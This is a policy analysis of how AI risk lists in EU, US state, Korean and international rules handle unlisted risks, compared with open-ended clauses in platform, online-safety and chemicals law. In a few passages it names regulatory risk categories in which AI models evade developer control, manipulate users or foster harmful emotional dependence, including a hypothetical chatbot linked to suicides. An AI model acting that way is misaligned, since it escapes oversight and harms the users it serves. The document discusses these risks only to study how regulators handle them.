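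Analysis of real use covers longer periods and far more people. In October 2025, when OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard tests, it estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users the company claimed at the time. This was OpenAI's own initial estimate, and attachment is not always harmful, but it suggests that an unlisted risk can be measured in practice.

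But OpenAI was counting something it had already decided to look for. To discover a new risk, analysts would have to group conversations by what they have in common and examine the groups that nobody expected. That requires access to very private data, which outside researchers rarely get. The AI Office could use Article 91 to request the results, and an embedded evaluator might be able to check them.

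Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody predicted. For its first report on the Act's lists, the Commission reviewed incidents that included sexual deepfakes, which the prohibitions did not expressly cover. Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, and these reports should be more detailed than news stories. However, they go through a confidential channel, according to the European Commission, so outside researchers cannot look for patterns in them.

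Businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act, including the duty to mitigate systemic risks. A company running a tutoring app might notice harmful behaviour by the model across thousands of pupils long before the provider does. Its complaint could give the AI Office grounds to request information.

### Does naming a risk lead to testing?

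Evaluators may test as they do because they follow the list of named risks. Alternatively, drafters and evaluators may both favour what is easy to measure, in which case a longer list would change little.

The benchmark figures suggest that whether a risk is named does not generally explain whether it gets tested. Researchers developed the main tests for bias and hallucination years before the Code existed. They did this because these failures were already visible in models and, probably, because questions with known answers are easy to score. The Code's drafters later left bias off the named list, even though some of the best available tests were for bias.

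That choice also suggests that the drafters did not select risks by how easy they were to measure. They named loss of control and harmful manipulation, which were both hard to test for, and dropped discrimination, which was easier.

Naming a risk seems to matter more for new work. The AI Office's tender gives each named risk a separate contract with its own experts and thresholds, while a single contract covers all sociotechnical risks. The taskforce devoted part of a meeting to manipulation scenarios, and in 2026 Google published a way to test for manipulation. Some of this would have happened anyway, since companies were already worried about weapons and hacking. But a risk becomes easier to measure once a regulator commissions tests for it, so how easily a risk can be measured depends partly on earlier decisions about which risks to name.

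The sociotechnical contract also fits this account. The AI Office named and budgeted for those risks without having discovered them through open-ended testing. Contractors are now developing new tools, although researchers had long been testing for one of the risks, bias.

*Bench-2-CoP* cannot show whether the Code's list of risks influences what evaluators test, because its benchmarks all reflect priorities from before the final Code. Repeating the analysis with tests published after July 2025 would be more informative. Manipulation and emotional dependence are about equally hard to measure, so if tests for manipulation had multiplied while tests for emotional dependence had not, that would be good evidence that evaluators follow the list when choosing what to test.

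## How do other AI laws and agreements keep their risk lists open?

Outside the EU, lawmakers have mostly made it easier to change who must comply than to change which risks the law covers. South Korea is the main exception. Its government can add whole areas to its list of high-impact AI uses by decree, though it has not added any. The European Commission has no such power under the AI Act. The main international agreements name few risks or none, and companies face no penalty for ignoring these agreements.

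| Instrument | What it lists | Who can add to it | What the power or review covers | Must developers look beyond the list? | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Three kinds of catastrophic risk | The legislature | Yearly official advice, only on which models and developers the law covers | No | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same three | The legislature | Yearly official advice on any part of the law, including risks | No, but a state office can require more reporting | None, as the law applies from 1 January 2027 |
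| South Korea's AI Basic Act: high-impact systems | Ten areas of use | The government, by decree | Areas of use | Only for systems in a listed area | No area added |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act: most advanced models | No closed list of risks | No addition needed | The computing threshold, by decree | Yes | No results apparent |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | No named risks | Each company, for itself | Risks and thresholds | Yes, but voluntarily | Companies have published their own lists |
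| G7 Hiroshima code | Seven groups of risks | The G7 governments | Any part of the code | Yes, but voluntarily | No revision apparent |
| Council of Europe convention | No specific AI risks | The countries that have joined, unanimously | Any part of the treaty | No direct duty on developers | No amendment apparent |

### California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), has two parts. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

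- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

This is a closed list. Suppose a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in unrelated conversations over a year. The deaths would exceed the threshold but would not arise from a single incident, and encouraging suicide is not one of the three kinds of conduct. A developer could therefore leave this danger out of its framework and still comply.

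The list does leave the method open. If a model stole a billion dollars through a type of fraud nobody had foreseen, the theft would still count.

Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions currently use thresholds of 10^26 operations of training computation and, for large developers, $500 million in annual revenue. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee likewise describes the department's role as advising on which entities the law should cover.

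The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. These criteria are sensible for a computing threshold but would be little help in spotting a new hazard.

California had earlier considered giving officials more power over which models an AI law would cover. In 2024, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed letting a state agency update the definition of "covered model" in SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed.

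New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, but its review is broader. From 2028, a new office in the state's financial regulator must report every year, and the report can include "recommended updates to this article", according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The office could therefore recommend adding a fourth kind of catastrophic risk to the definition, though the legislature would have to make the change.

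The office can also make rules to implement the law and require developers to report or publish more information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this authority as broad. The office might use it to ask developers which risks they considered and rejected. A company could object that any extra reporting must be consistent with the law's purpose, and that catastrophic risk is the only kind of risk the law defines. The office's power to implement the law almost certainly does not allow it to rewrite that definition.

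Incident reports are unlikely to reveal the gaps in either state's list, because developers must report only defined "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of it. A death linked to emotional dependence on a chatbot would normally fall outside the definition. Signatories of the EU Code, by contrast, must report any death involving their model.

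### South Korea's unused power

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places extra duties on systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in any of ten areas, including energy, healthcare, transport and the assessment of school pupils. The government can use a presidential decree to add "other areas" with a significant impact on those interests, according to CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

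South Korea's government can add a new area by decree, without a vote in parliament and without having to show that the area is as risky as the existing ones. It could therefore list companion chatbots, which fit none of the EU's eight areas well. One of the Korean law's ten entries is also loosely worded, covering judgements with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, "such as" decisions on jobs and loans. It might therefore cover tenant screening without an amendment.

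The government had a chance to use this power when it wrote the first decree, but Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reported that the draft added no areas. The accompanying guidelines also generally excluded surveillance technology that does not directly threaten life or physical safety, Lee reported. Hyundai Steel had recently been criticised for patrolling one of its plants with robotic dogs, which opponents saw as a way to monitor workers, but the robots would probably not count as high-impact.

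After a public consultation, the government decided to keep the decree largely as drafted, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). The list still had ten areas in September 2026, when the newspaper 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026) reported that the science ministry was collecting examples of harm and revising its guidelines. The ministry hoped to finish in January 2027. It had few cases to learn from because companies had asked it only about ten times to confirm whether a system was high-impact.

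The guidelines can also narrow what the list covers. Eichen, in *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, explains that a system in a listed area generally does not count as high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. Such human review is a factor in many areas, but not all. As in the EU, officials can change the law's reach considerably through interpretation, without amending the list.

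Some members of parliament have tried to amend the law instead, introducing nine bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would add AI that strongly influences how employers assign work and manage staff. The government could make the same change by decree, but members of parliament cannot, so this fast procedure is of little use if the government prefers to wait.

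South Korea's separate rules for the most advanced models come closer to an open-ended clause. They apply to state-of-the-art models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. According to Eichen, developers must identify systemic risks, errors, bias, security vulnerabilities and possible misuse. They must update their assessments every quarter, using a team independent of the development, business and marketing departments.

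Developers must also send the ministry new documents within a month of discovering new risks. This deals directly with unlisted risks, and it names bias, which the EU Code mentions only as an example to consider. But much of the detail comes from non-binding guidelines. Fines under the Act are at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry has promised not to impose any for at least a year.

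### Agreements without a closed list

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in May 2024, contain no list of risks. Each company promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Each could choose which risks to cover, and could have included concentration of power or harm to mental health.

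Although the text is open-ended, most companies' frameworks cover the same few risks. The commitments may have had little influence on which risks companies chose, because the first frameworks date from 2023.

In the Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, the G7 governments asked developers to identify and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. They highlighted seven groups of risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, discrimination and threats to democratic values. They called the code a living document, so they can revise it without a treaty or a parliamentary vote, but they would all have to agree.

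Since 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code. The questions cover how companies classify risks and identify new ones. The answers are public, whereas the EU's Model Reports are usually confidential. But the companies describe their own practices, and taking part is voluntary.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires countries to have measures for identifying and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether some uses of AI need a ban. It does not name those uses, which makes it very flexible, but its duties fall on countries, so developers have to do only what national law requires.

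New entries would often have little legal effect at the national level too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined provisions in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions where no company develops frontier models, and found that only 22 percent were in binding law.

### Did the lists copy one another?

New York clearly copied its list from California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the governor had threatened to veto the bill unless the legislature replaced its text with California's. The two sides compromised by replacing much of it.

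The EU also clearly drew on the Hiroshima code. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it supports codes of practice, and a recital describes those approaches in language very close to the Hiroshima code's. Both texts include the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The Hiroshima list in turn resembles commitments that US companies had made to the White House three months earlier.

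The Code of Practice refers to these international approaches when it introduces its four specified risks. But the Hiroshima code and the recital also mention discrimination, privacy and disinformation, which the Code's drafters left out of the four. Borrowing from these sources therefore helps explain where the candidate risks came from, but not why the drafters kept these four.

There is less evidence that California copied the EU. SB 53's findings credit a state working group and describe developers' existing published frameworks as industry best practice. California's list omits harmful manipulation and counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, whereas the EU Code is mainly concerned with models that help human attackers. A comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which Schwab and her co-authors cite, also found that the two laws use different categories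 of harm.

The similarities between California's list and the EU's probably come more from the categories that companies and AI safety researchers were already using by 2023 than from independent study. The governments' agreement would be good evidence that they had found the main dangers if they had studied AI separately, but it is weaker evidence if they started from the same few documents.

### When only one list changes

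If the EU added emotional dependence to the Code in 2027, no other list would change automatically. California's Department of Technology could not propose the same addition through its yearly review, which does not cover risks. New York's office could recommend it in 2028, South Korea could add companion chatbots by decree, and the G7 would need a new agreement. A risk missing from all these lists has to be added to each one separately, by institutions with different evidence and political priorities.

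Ties between the lists can also keep them from changing. California's department must consider "widely accepted national and international standards" and must align its definitions with federal law where that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If other governments are equally reluctant to depart from international practice, each may wait for another to change its list first.

Countries that did not help write the common texts may find it especially hard to change them. Schwab and colleagues point out that eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its convention, but none was in Africa. Cameroon and Ghana joined the relevant committee as observers only in 2025, after its members had settled the text.

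A change made for one market may still affect people elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda, who argues that the Code's safety measures mostly concern the model itself and that building a different version for each market would be expensive for developers. If a company made its model less likely to encourage dependence in order to satisfy the EU, users in California would probably benefit too. Schwab and colleagues also cite Christoph, who expects companies to provide full documentation in Europe and much less elsewhere. Both could be right, since a company could release the same safer model in every market but provide the full evidence of its safety only in the EU.

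The best argument for common categories is that they make results comparable. Researchers can use the same test to check whether models from several countries help with biological weapons, and a developer can use one set of results for several regulators. South Korea already lets companies reuse fundamental rights assessments they carried out under the EU AI Act. If every government chose its own categories, small safety teams might spend much of their time rewriting the same findings.

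This is a good reason to share definitions and tests, but categories with the same name don't always cover the same risks. Results on "cyber" risk are hard to compare if one regulator asks whether a model helps human hackers and another asks whether it attacks on its own. The lists also don't have to be the same length. If the EU added emotional dependence, results on biological weapons would be as comparable as before. Developers would have to pay for an extra set of tests, and the AI Office would have to show that the new risk justified the expense.

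## What have open-ended clauses achieved in older areas of regulation?

Regulators have used an open-ended clause in the EU's chemicals law to list several dozen dangerous substances. The EU's law on online platforms has a similar clause, but social media companies used it to add only one category of risk in the first two rounds of risk assessments, and that category overlaps with risks the law already names.

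Two other regimes have had intermediate results. Britain's online safety regulator has identified two kinds of content harmful to children that Parliament had not listed. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its member states did not change the lists that guide routine inspections until 2019.

### The Digital Services Act: broad groups and few additions

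The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires their providers to assess "any systemic risks" that arise from how they design and run their services or from how people use them. The assessment must include four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
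- harm to civic discourse, elections or public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

Providers must repeat the assessment every year and, as *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) points out, before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. They publish the results, and independent auditors check whether the providers have complied with the law.

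These groups are broad enough to cover hazards that hardly existed when the law was written. In its 2025 assessment, Instagram described nudification tools as an emerging trend that could affect the risk of sexual exploitation. Lawmakers had to amend the AI Act to address these tools, but they did not have to amend the DSA. However, the AI Act now bans the tools, whereas Article 34 of the DSA only requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk.

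Mental well-being is another example. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators that enforce the DSA, noted concerns about the effect of AI chatbots on minors' well-being. A platform with a built-in chatbot must assess that effect because the DSA names well-being. If the developer of the underlying model has signed the Code of Practice, it may still decide that the same harm is not systemic.

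Platforms have rarely gone beyond the four groups. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, examined the first two rounds of assessments by social media platforms and found one notable exception, Meta's "Deceptive and Misleading" category for Facebook and Instagram. It covers behaviour and content designed to deceive or defraud users, usually for personal gain. Other companies only divided the existing groups more finely, for example by separating terrorist content from hate speech.

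It is debatable whether Meta's category was a real addition. Fraud is illegal, and consumer protection is one of the fundamental rights Article 34 mentions. The Board discusses scams under both headings. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, still count Meta's category as additional to the risks the DSA requires Facebook to assess.

Meta had identified a serious problem. According to the European Board for Digital Services, by 2026 providers, civil society groups and regulators all considered financial scams among the most prominent systemic risks. A study commissioned by Austria's regulator reached a similar conclusion about scam advertising on Facebook and Instagram (reported in MLex's *Scam ads on Meta platforms pose systemic risk, Austrian regulatory study says*). But Meta's decision to add a category did not require other platforms to do the same.

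Wikipedia considered a risk outside the groups, that a government will block the whole site in its country. This is the risk it worries about most. *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement* (Sullivan, 2025) reports that Wikipedia left it out of its assessment because it did not consider blocking a systemic risk in the EU or one clearly linked to the site's design, functioning or use. That is a fair reading of Article 34, but it also shows how a provider can satisfy an open-ended duty by deciding that its main worry falls outside the definition.

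Such decisions are hard to challenge because the DSA never defines "systemic risk". Sullivan reports that the Commission had not clarified the term and that companies declined to offer their own definitions. Hacker and colleagues cite work by Kaesling and Wolf on sustainability, which shows how hard it can be to tell a systemic harm from a local one. For example, if an online marketplace encourages people to buy cheap clothes and throw them away after a few weeks, the DSA does not make clear whether the marketplace must assess the environmental damage.

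### What publication and audits revealed

Publishing the assessments has exposed large gaps within the four groups. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an advocacy organisation, reviewed three years of assessments by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026). None covered all the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, even though the duty is not limited to particular rights. The platforms generally chose the most visible or least contested rights.

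TikTok, for example, listed the five rights it considered most relevant and gave fundamental rights a single overall risk rating of "medium". It did not explain how it had chosen the five or how severely its service affected each. ECNL also found that no platform had meaningfully assessed how its own systems affected privacy. YouTube discussed outsiders' access to personal data but not its own use of profiling for advertising.

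ECNL judged the reports against its own recommendations, so a more lenient reader might have found fewer faults. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found a similar bias in many first-round assessments, which concentrated on what users post and neglected how the platform's design contributes to harm. This fits the streetlight effect, since a company can count the posts it removes much more easily than it can measure its recommendation algorithm's effect on teenagers' sleep.

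Later rounds have done little to correct this. ECNL found the second and third better organised but no better in substance. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which compares how platforms assessed risks to elections and public debate, likewise found that the companies had consolidated their approach but learned little.

Published data lets outsiders ask questions that a company has avoided. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 moderation decisions that users complained about, or 51 percent. TikTok restored about 43 percent of the content in the complaints it received, while claiming that its automated moderation was more than 98 percent accurate. Both of TikTok's figures could be right, because people mostly appeal when they think the platform has made a mistake. But neither company discussed the reversals in its assessment of risks to free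 expression, and ECNL is right that a serious assessment should have done so.

Publication also has a drawback. Sullivan observes that companies wrote the assessments defensively because they knew that governments, litigants and campaigners would read them. The Model Reports under the AI Code of Practice are confidential, so they could in principle be franker, but nobody outside the AI Office can check whether they are.

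Audits have put little pressure on companies to search more widely for risks. Sullivan explains that the Commission did not give auditors objective criteria for judging a risk assessment, so the audited company often had to define what the law required of it. When the Commission was investigating a platform's risk assessment, most auditors declined to give an opinion. The accounting firm KPMG compared the audit reports for 2024/2025 and found that most negative opinions concerned content moderation, such as how platforms handle complaints.

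### What the official reports and enforcement added

Each year, the Board must work with the Commission to identify the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. It published its first report in November 2025 and its second on 1 July 2026. The second covers 25 services and draws on submissions from more than 30 outside organisations and on published research.

The European Board for Digital Services drew on platforms' own reports, but also included risks the platforms had missed if several independent experts had corroborated them. Civil society organisations pointed out, for example, that abusive partners use surveillance apps from large app stores, and that some platforms' payments to content creators can reward fraud. Both fitted into the existing groups of risks.

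The Board organised its chapter on risks in the order of Article 34, so a risk outside the four groups had no obvious place in it. This may have discouraged additions, or the groups may be broad enough to cover almost everything that worries people about online platforms. The reports alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Watolla criticises the first report for summarising platforms' assessments without comparing them. A comparison would be difficult because the companies rate risks on different scales. Snapchat, for instance, uses three levels of severity, X uses five and Google has no published scale. Watolla also accuses the Board of covering only harms that have already occurred, but she seems to have misread the sentence she quotes, which explains that the Board did not compile an overview of risks that had materialised.

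The Board has no power to require platforms to assess a fifth group of risks. It also states that its report is not guidance on how to comply. A platform could therefore read about a newly identified risk and still leave it out of its assessment.

So far, the Commission has enforced the risk assessment duty only for risks named in the list. Its first decision against a company for a poor risk assessment came on 28 May 2026, almost three years after the first assessments were due. The Commission found that the marketplace Temu had not diligently assessed the risk of illegal products, which belongs to the first group on the list. An earlier fine of €120 million against X concerned transparency rules, according to Rijo.

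This record is an imperfect guide to what AI developers will do. The Code's four specified risks are much narrower than the DSA's four groups, which include fundamental rights and public health, so the Code leaves more risks to be identified. A lack of additions is therefore less worrying under the DSA than it would be under the Code. The platforms' handling of fundamental rights is more relevant. They could choose what to examine within this open-ended category, and they mostly chose obvious risks.

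### The Online Safety Act: two additions by the regulator

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 sorts content that is harmful to children into three tiers. "Primary priority content" includes pornography and the promotion of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. "Priority content" includes bullying, violence and dangerous stunts. The open-ended tier, "non-designated content", covers anything else that presents, in the words quoted by the regulator Ofcom, "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children" in the UK.

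The duties are strictest for primary priority content. Services must use age checks to prevent children of any age from encountering it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes the duties for the other two tiers as less onerous. When services assess risks, they must look for non-designated content. If they find any, they must tell Ofcom what kind it is and how often it occurs.

In a consultation in May 2024, Ofcom proposed "body image content" and "depressive content" as possible kinds of non-designated content, without waiting for services to report any, and asked for more evidence. In September it met eating disorder charities, mental health organisations and academics. Ofcom's *Note from expert roundtable on 'Body image content'* records that they found the subject hard to define, because it could include some fitness videos as well as posts promoting diet culture.

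The final categories, published in April 2025, were more precise. One covers content that stigmatises body types or physical features, and the other content that promotes depression, hopelessness and despair. Ofcom's *The causes and impacts of online harms to children* concludes that both meet the legal definition, particularly because of the effects on children who see large amounts of such content.

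Watching hundreds of gloomy videos in a week might be harmful even if watching one is not. Ofcom showed that a regulator can recognise this kind of cumulative harm without a dramatic incident, which is relevant to emotional dependence on chatbots.

Both categories now have their own chapters of evidence in Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks*, alongside the kinds of content that Parliament named. Both are also closely related to those kinds, body stigma to eating disorders and content promoting despair to suicide and self-harm. The clause let Ofcom fill gaps in Parliament's list, but it has not yet led to anything very different from what Parliament had in mind.

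It is unclear what services have found themselves, because they send their notifications to Ofcom and need not publish them. A company may have reported a third kind of content without the public knowing. The Act also gives services a reason not to search thoroughly, because their safety duties over non-designated content cover only the kinds identified in their own latest risk assessment. Signatories of the AI Code face a similar incentive with unlisted risks.

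Non-designated content can also move up to a stricter tier. Ofcom must review harm to children at least every three years and advise the government on whether to change the two named tiers. It collected evidence for such a report from 10 February to 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications opened consultation on statutory report* (2026). In its reply, *Ofcom Call for Evidence Content Harmful to Children* (2026), the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) suggested that body stigma content could become priority content.

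The government has already expanded a separate list of serious crimes in the same law. In December 2025, it added cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm to the more than 130 "priority offences" that companies must take proactive measures against, Computer Weekly reports. Encouraging self-harm was already a lower-priority offence under the Act, so its addition strengthened the duties attached to a known harm.

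Ofcom has an advantage over the AI Office in this work because it can study videos and posts that children see every day, whereas conversations with a chatbot are private. Ofcom also published detailed guidance on risk assessments before the assessments were due, while the Commission gave platforms very little guidance under the DSA.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention: a general ban with narrower inspections

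The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, separates what it prohibits from what inspectors routinely check. Article II defines a chemical weapon to include any toxic chemical, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A chemist who invents a new poison for use in war breaks the ban even if the poison is on no list.

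The convention's routine verification relies on three schedules of chemicals. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as sarin. Member states must declare any production of these, and each state may hold no more than one tonne in total, for purposes such as research into protection against chemical weapons. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with wider industrial uses. Inspectors can also visit some plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, but the strictest checks apply to scheduled chemicals.

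The general ban has worked as intended in one respect, by covering a chemical that is not on the schedules. Chlorine is unlisted because industry uses it in enormous quantities, for example to treat drinking water, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could still treat its use in Syria as a chemical attack. In 2023 they concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018.

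The novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War, are a less encouraging case. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on them, revealed the programme in 1992 and published chemical structures in a 2008 book. The agents were illegal as weapons from the day the convention took effect, but they were not on its schedules. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers reported that they had too little information to comment on whether novichoks existed or what their properties were.

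In March 2018, attackers used a novichok against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of novichoks to Schedule 1, and Russia then made its own proposal. In November 2019, the member states approved four new entries by consensus. These were the first changes to the convention's schedules, and they took effect in June 2020.

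The convention sets time limits for evaluating a technical change, and the process was reasonably fast, taking about 20 months from proposal to effect. The long delay came before the proposal. Any member state could have proposed adding the novichoks years earlier, but none did until after an attack.

A general ban can therefore justify condemning an unlisted weapon after someone uses it, while inspectors still look mainly for listed ones. The AI Act could develop the same weakness if the AI Office used its open-ended powers only after a serious incident and regularly tested only for the Code's four risks.

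The comparison is weaker on what makes something dangerous. The convention can distinguish chlorine for a swimming pool from chlorine for a bomb by the owner's purpose. An AI developer usually has no harmful purpose, so regulators must judge what its model could do in other people's hands or on its own.

### REACH: substances of equivalent concern

Article 57 of the EU's main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), sets out which substances are "of very high concern". Most of the grounds are fixed, such as causing cancer, damaging fertility, or persisting in the environment while building up in living things. Article 57(f) adds an open-ended ground for substances with probable serious effects that give rise to an "equivalent level of concern".

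The clause gives hormone disruptors as an example but is not limited to them. Two manufacturers went to court after the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) used the clause to list industrial chemicals that cause severe breathing allergies. The EU courts upheld the listings, with the final ruling in 2017, and confirmed that the clause can cover types of harm it does not mention.

Once a substance is listed, suppliers must tell their business customers when a product contains more than 0.1 percent of it by weight, and must tell consumers who ask. Listing does not ban the substance, but the Commission can later require companies to seek permission to use it.

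REACH entered into force in 2007, and ECHA listed the first substance under Article 57(f) in December 2011. It was 4-tert-octylphenol, an industrial chemical that can disrupt the hormones of fish. By mid-2025 the full list had about 250 entries, several dozen of which rested at least partly on the open-ended ground. The exact count depends on how one treats group entries, which cover many related chemicals, and substances that ECHA first listed for another reason.

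The procedure in Article 59 has five main steps:

1. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, submits a dossier of scientific evidence.
2. ECHA publishes the proposal and invites comments from companies, campaigners and the public.
3. If anyone comments on the identification, the dossier goes to a committee of member state experts.
4. If the committee agrees unanimously, ECHA adds the substance to the list.
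5. If the committee is divided, the Commission must draft a decision within three months of receiving its opinion, and member states then vote.

An uncontested case usually takes about five months from dossier to listing, not counting the time needed to gather the evidence. Contested cases can take far longer. In August 2014, Denmark proposed listing four plasticisers as hormone disruptors that harm people. The committee agreed that they disrupt hormones but disagreed on whether this raised an equivalent level of concern, partly because the chemicals were already on the list for damaging reproduction. The Commission did not settle the matter until July 2017, because its deadline applied only to the draft decision.

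The clause has also helped regulators respond to a type of danger the original law did not describe. In 2019, ECHA listed a chemical used in the GenX process for making non-stick coatings. The chemical did not meet the law's test for building up in living things, but it lasts a very long time, spreads easily through water and can harm health. The Netherlands argued that this combination was as worrying as the dangers the law did describe, because water companies would struggle to remove the chemical from drinking water. The manufacturer challenged the listing and lost.

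In 2023, the Commission created hazard classes for persistent, mobile and toxic substances under a separate EU law on classifying chemicals. Regulators had first applied this idea case by case, but it is now a named category that every manufacturer must consider. This is the clearest example among the four regimes of an open-ended clause leading to a new fixed entry, although officials were already discussing mobile chemicals for other reasons.

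Chemicals are easier to list than the risks of AI because a molecule has the same properties in every laboratory, and a listing made today will still describe it in 20 years. AI developers can replace a model within months, and harms such as emotional dependence vary with the user as well as the model. Five months may be quick for a plasticiser but slow for a chatbot that gains tens of millions of users in its first week.

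### Which features accompanied additions?

The table covers additions to a list, so it leaves out new hazards that platforms assessed within the DSA's existing groups.

| | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act | Chemical Weapons Convention | REACH Article 57(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | One category, by one company, arguably covered already | Two kinds of content | Four schedule entries | Several dozen substances |
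| Who decides | Each platform, for itself | Ofcom and each service for the open-ended tier, the government for the named tiers | Member states | Expert committee, or the Commission and member states if it is divided |
| Who can propose | Anyone can submit evidence to the Board | Anyone can submit evidence to Ofcom | Any member state | Any EU member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request |
| Deadlines | Yearly assessments and reports, but none for deciding on a new group | Ofcom's advice at least every three years | For evaluating technical changes | For most steps, but not for the final decision in divided cases |
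| What is public | Assessments, audits and annual reports | Ofcom's evidence and conclusions, but not most services' full assessments | Decisions and the updated schedules | Proposals, responses to comments, and decisions |

Additions were most common where a named body had to decide on a specific proposal. Once Denmark had submitted its dossiers on plasticisers, the REACH committee had to take a position, and when it failed to agree, the question went to the Commission. Nobody has a comparable duty under the DSA. If a civil society group showed that a marketplace was causing serious environmental damage, the Board could mention it, but no authority would have to rule on whether every marketplace must assess such damage.

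Published findings and outside evidence do not seem to be enough without such a duty. The DSA makes more of companies' own risk assessments public than the other three laws, and dozens of organisations contribute to the Board's reports. Both have helped critics identify weak assessments, but neither has led to a new group of risks being added.

A right to propose is useful only if someone exercises it. Every member state of the Chemical Weapons Convention had that right for two decades, but governments may have hesitated to use it because they did not want to draw attention to how novichoks are made. Denmark and the Netherlands employed chemists who could prepare a case. Ofcom went further by commissioning research itself, so it did not depend on anyone else to start the process.

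Deadlines helped most with routine work. ECHA normally updates its list twice a year, which gives member states a date to aim for. But the three years spent on the Danish plasticisers show that a deadline for one step does little to prevent delay if officials can wait indefinitely at the next.

These patterns come from four chosen cases and do not prove what caused the additions. The REACH list may have grown mainly because thousands of chemicals can be named one by one. There may have been few additions under the DSA because its groups left little out. Lawmakers may also be more willing to create a decision-making body in fields where the science is already good enough to support decisions. A fair test would need many more laws, including some that imposed a duty to decide but led to no additions.

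The AI rules resemble the DSA more than REACH in this respect. Developers decide for themselves under Measure 2.1 of the Code. For Annex III, no member state can submit a dossier on companion chatbots, for example, and require a ruling within a set time. The Commission was therefore free to leave the question of therapy chatbots open in its first review.
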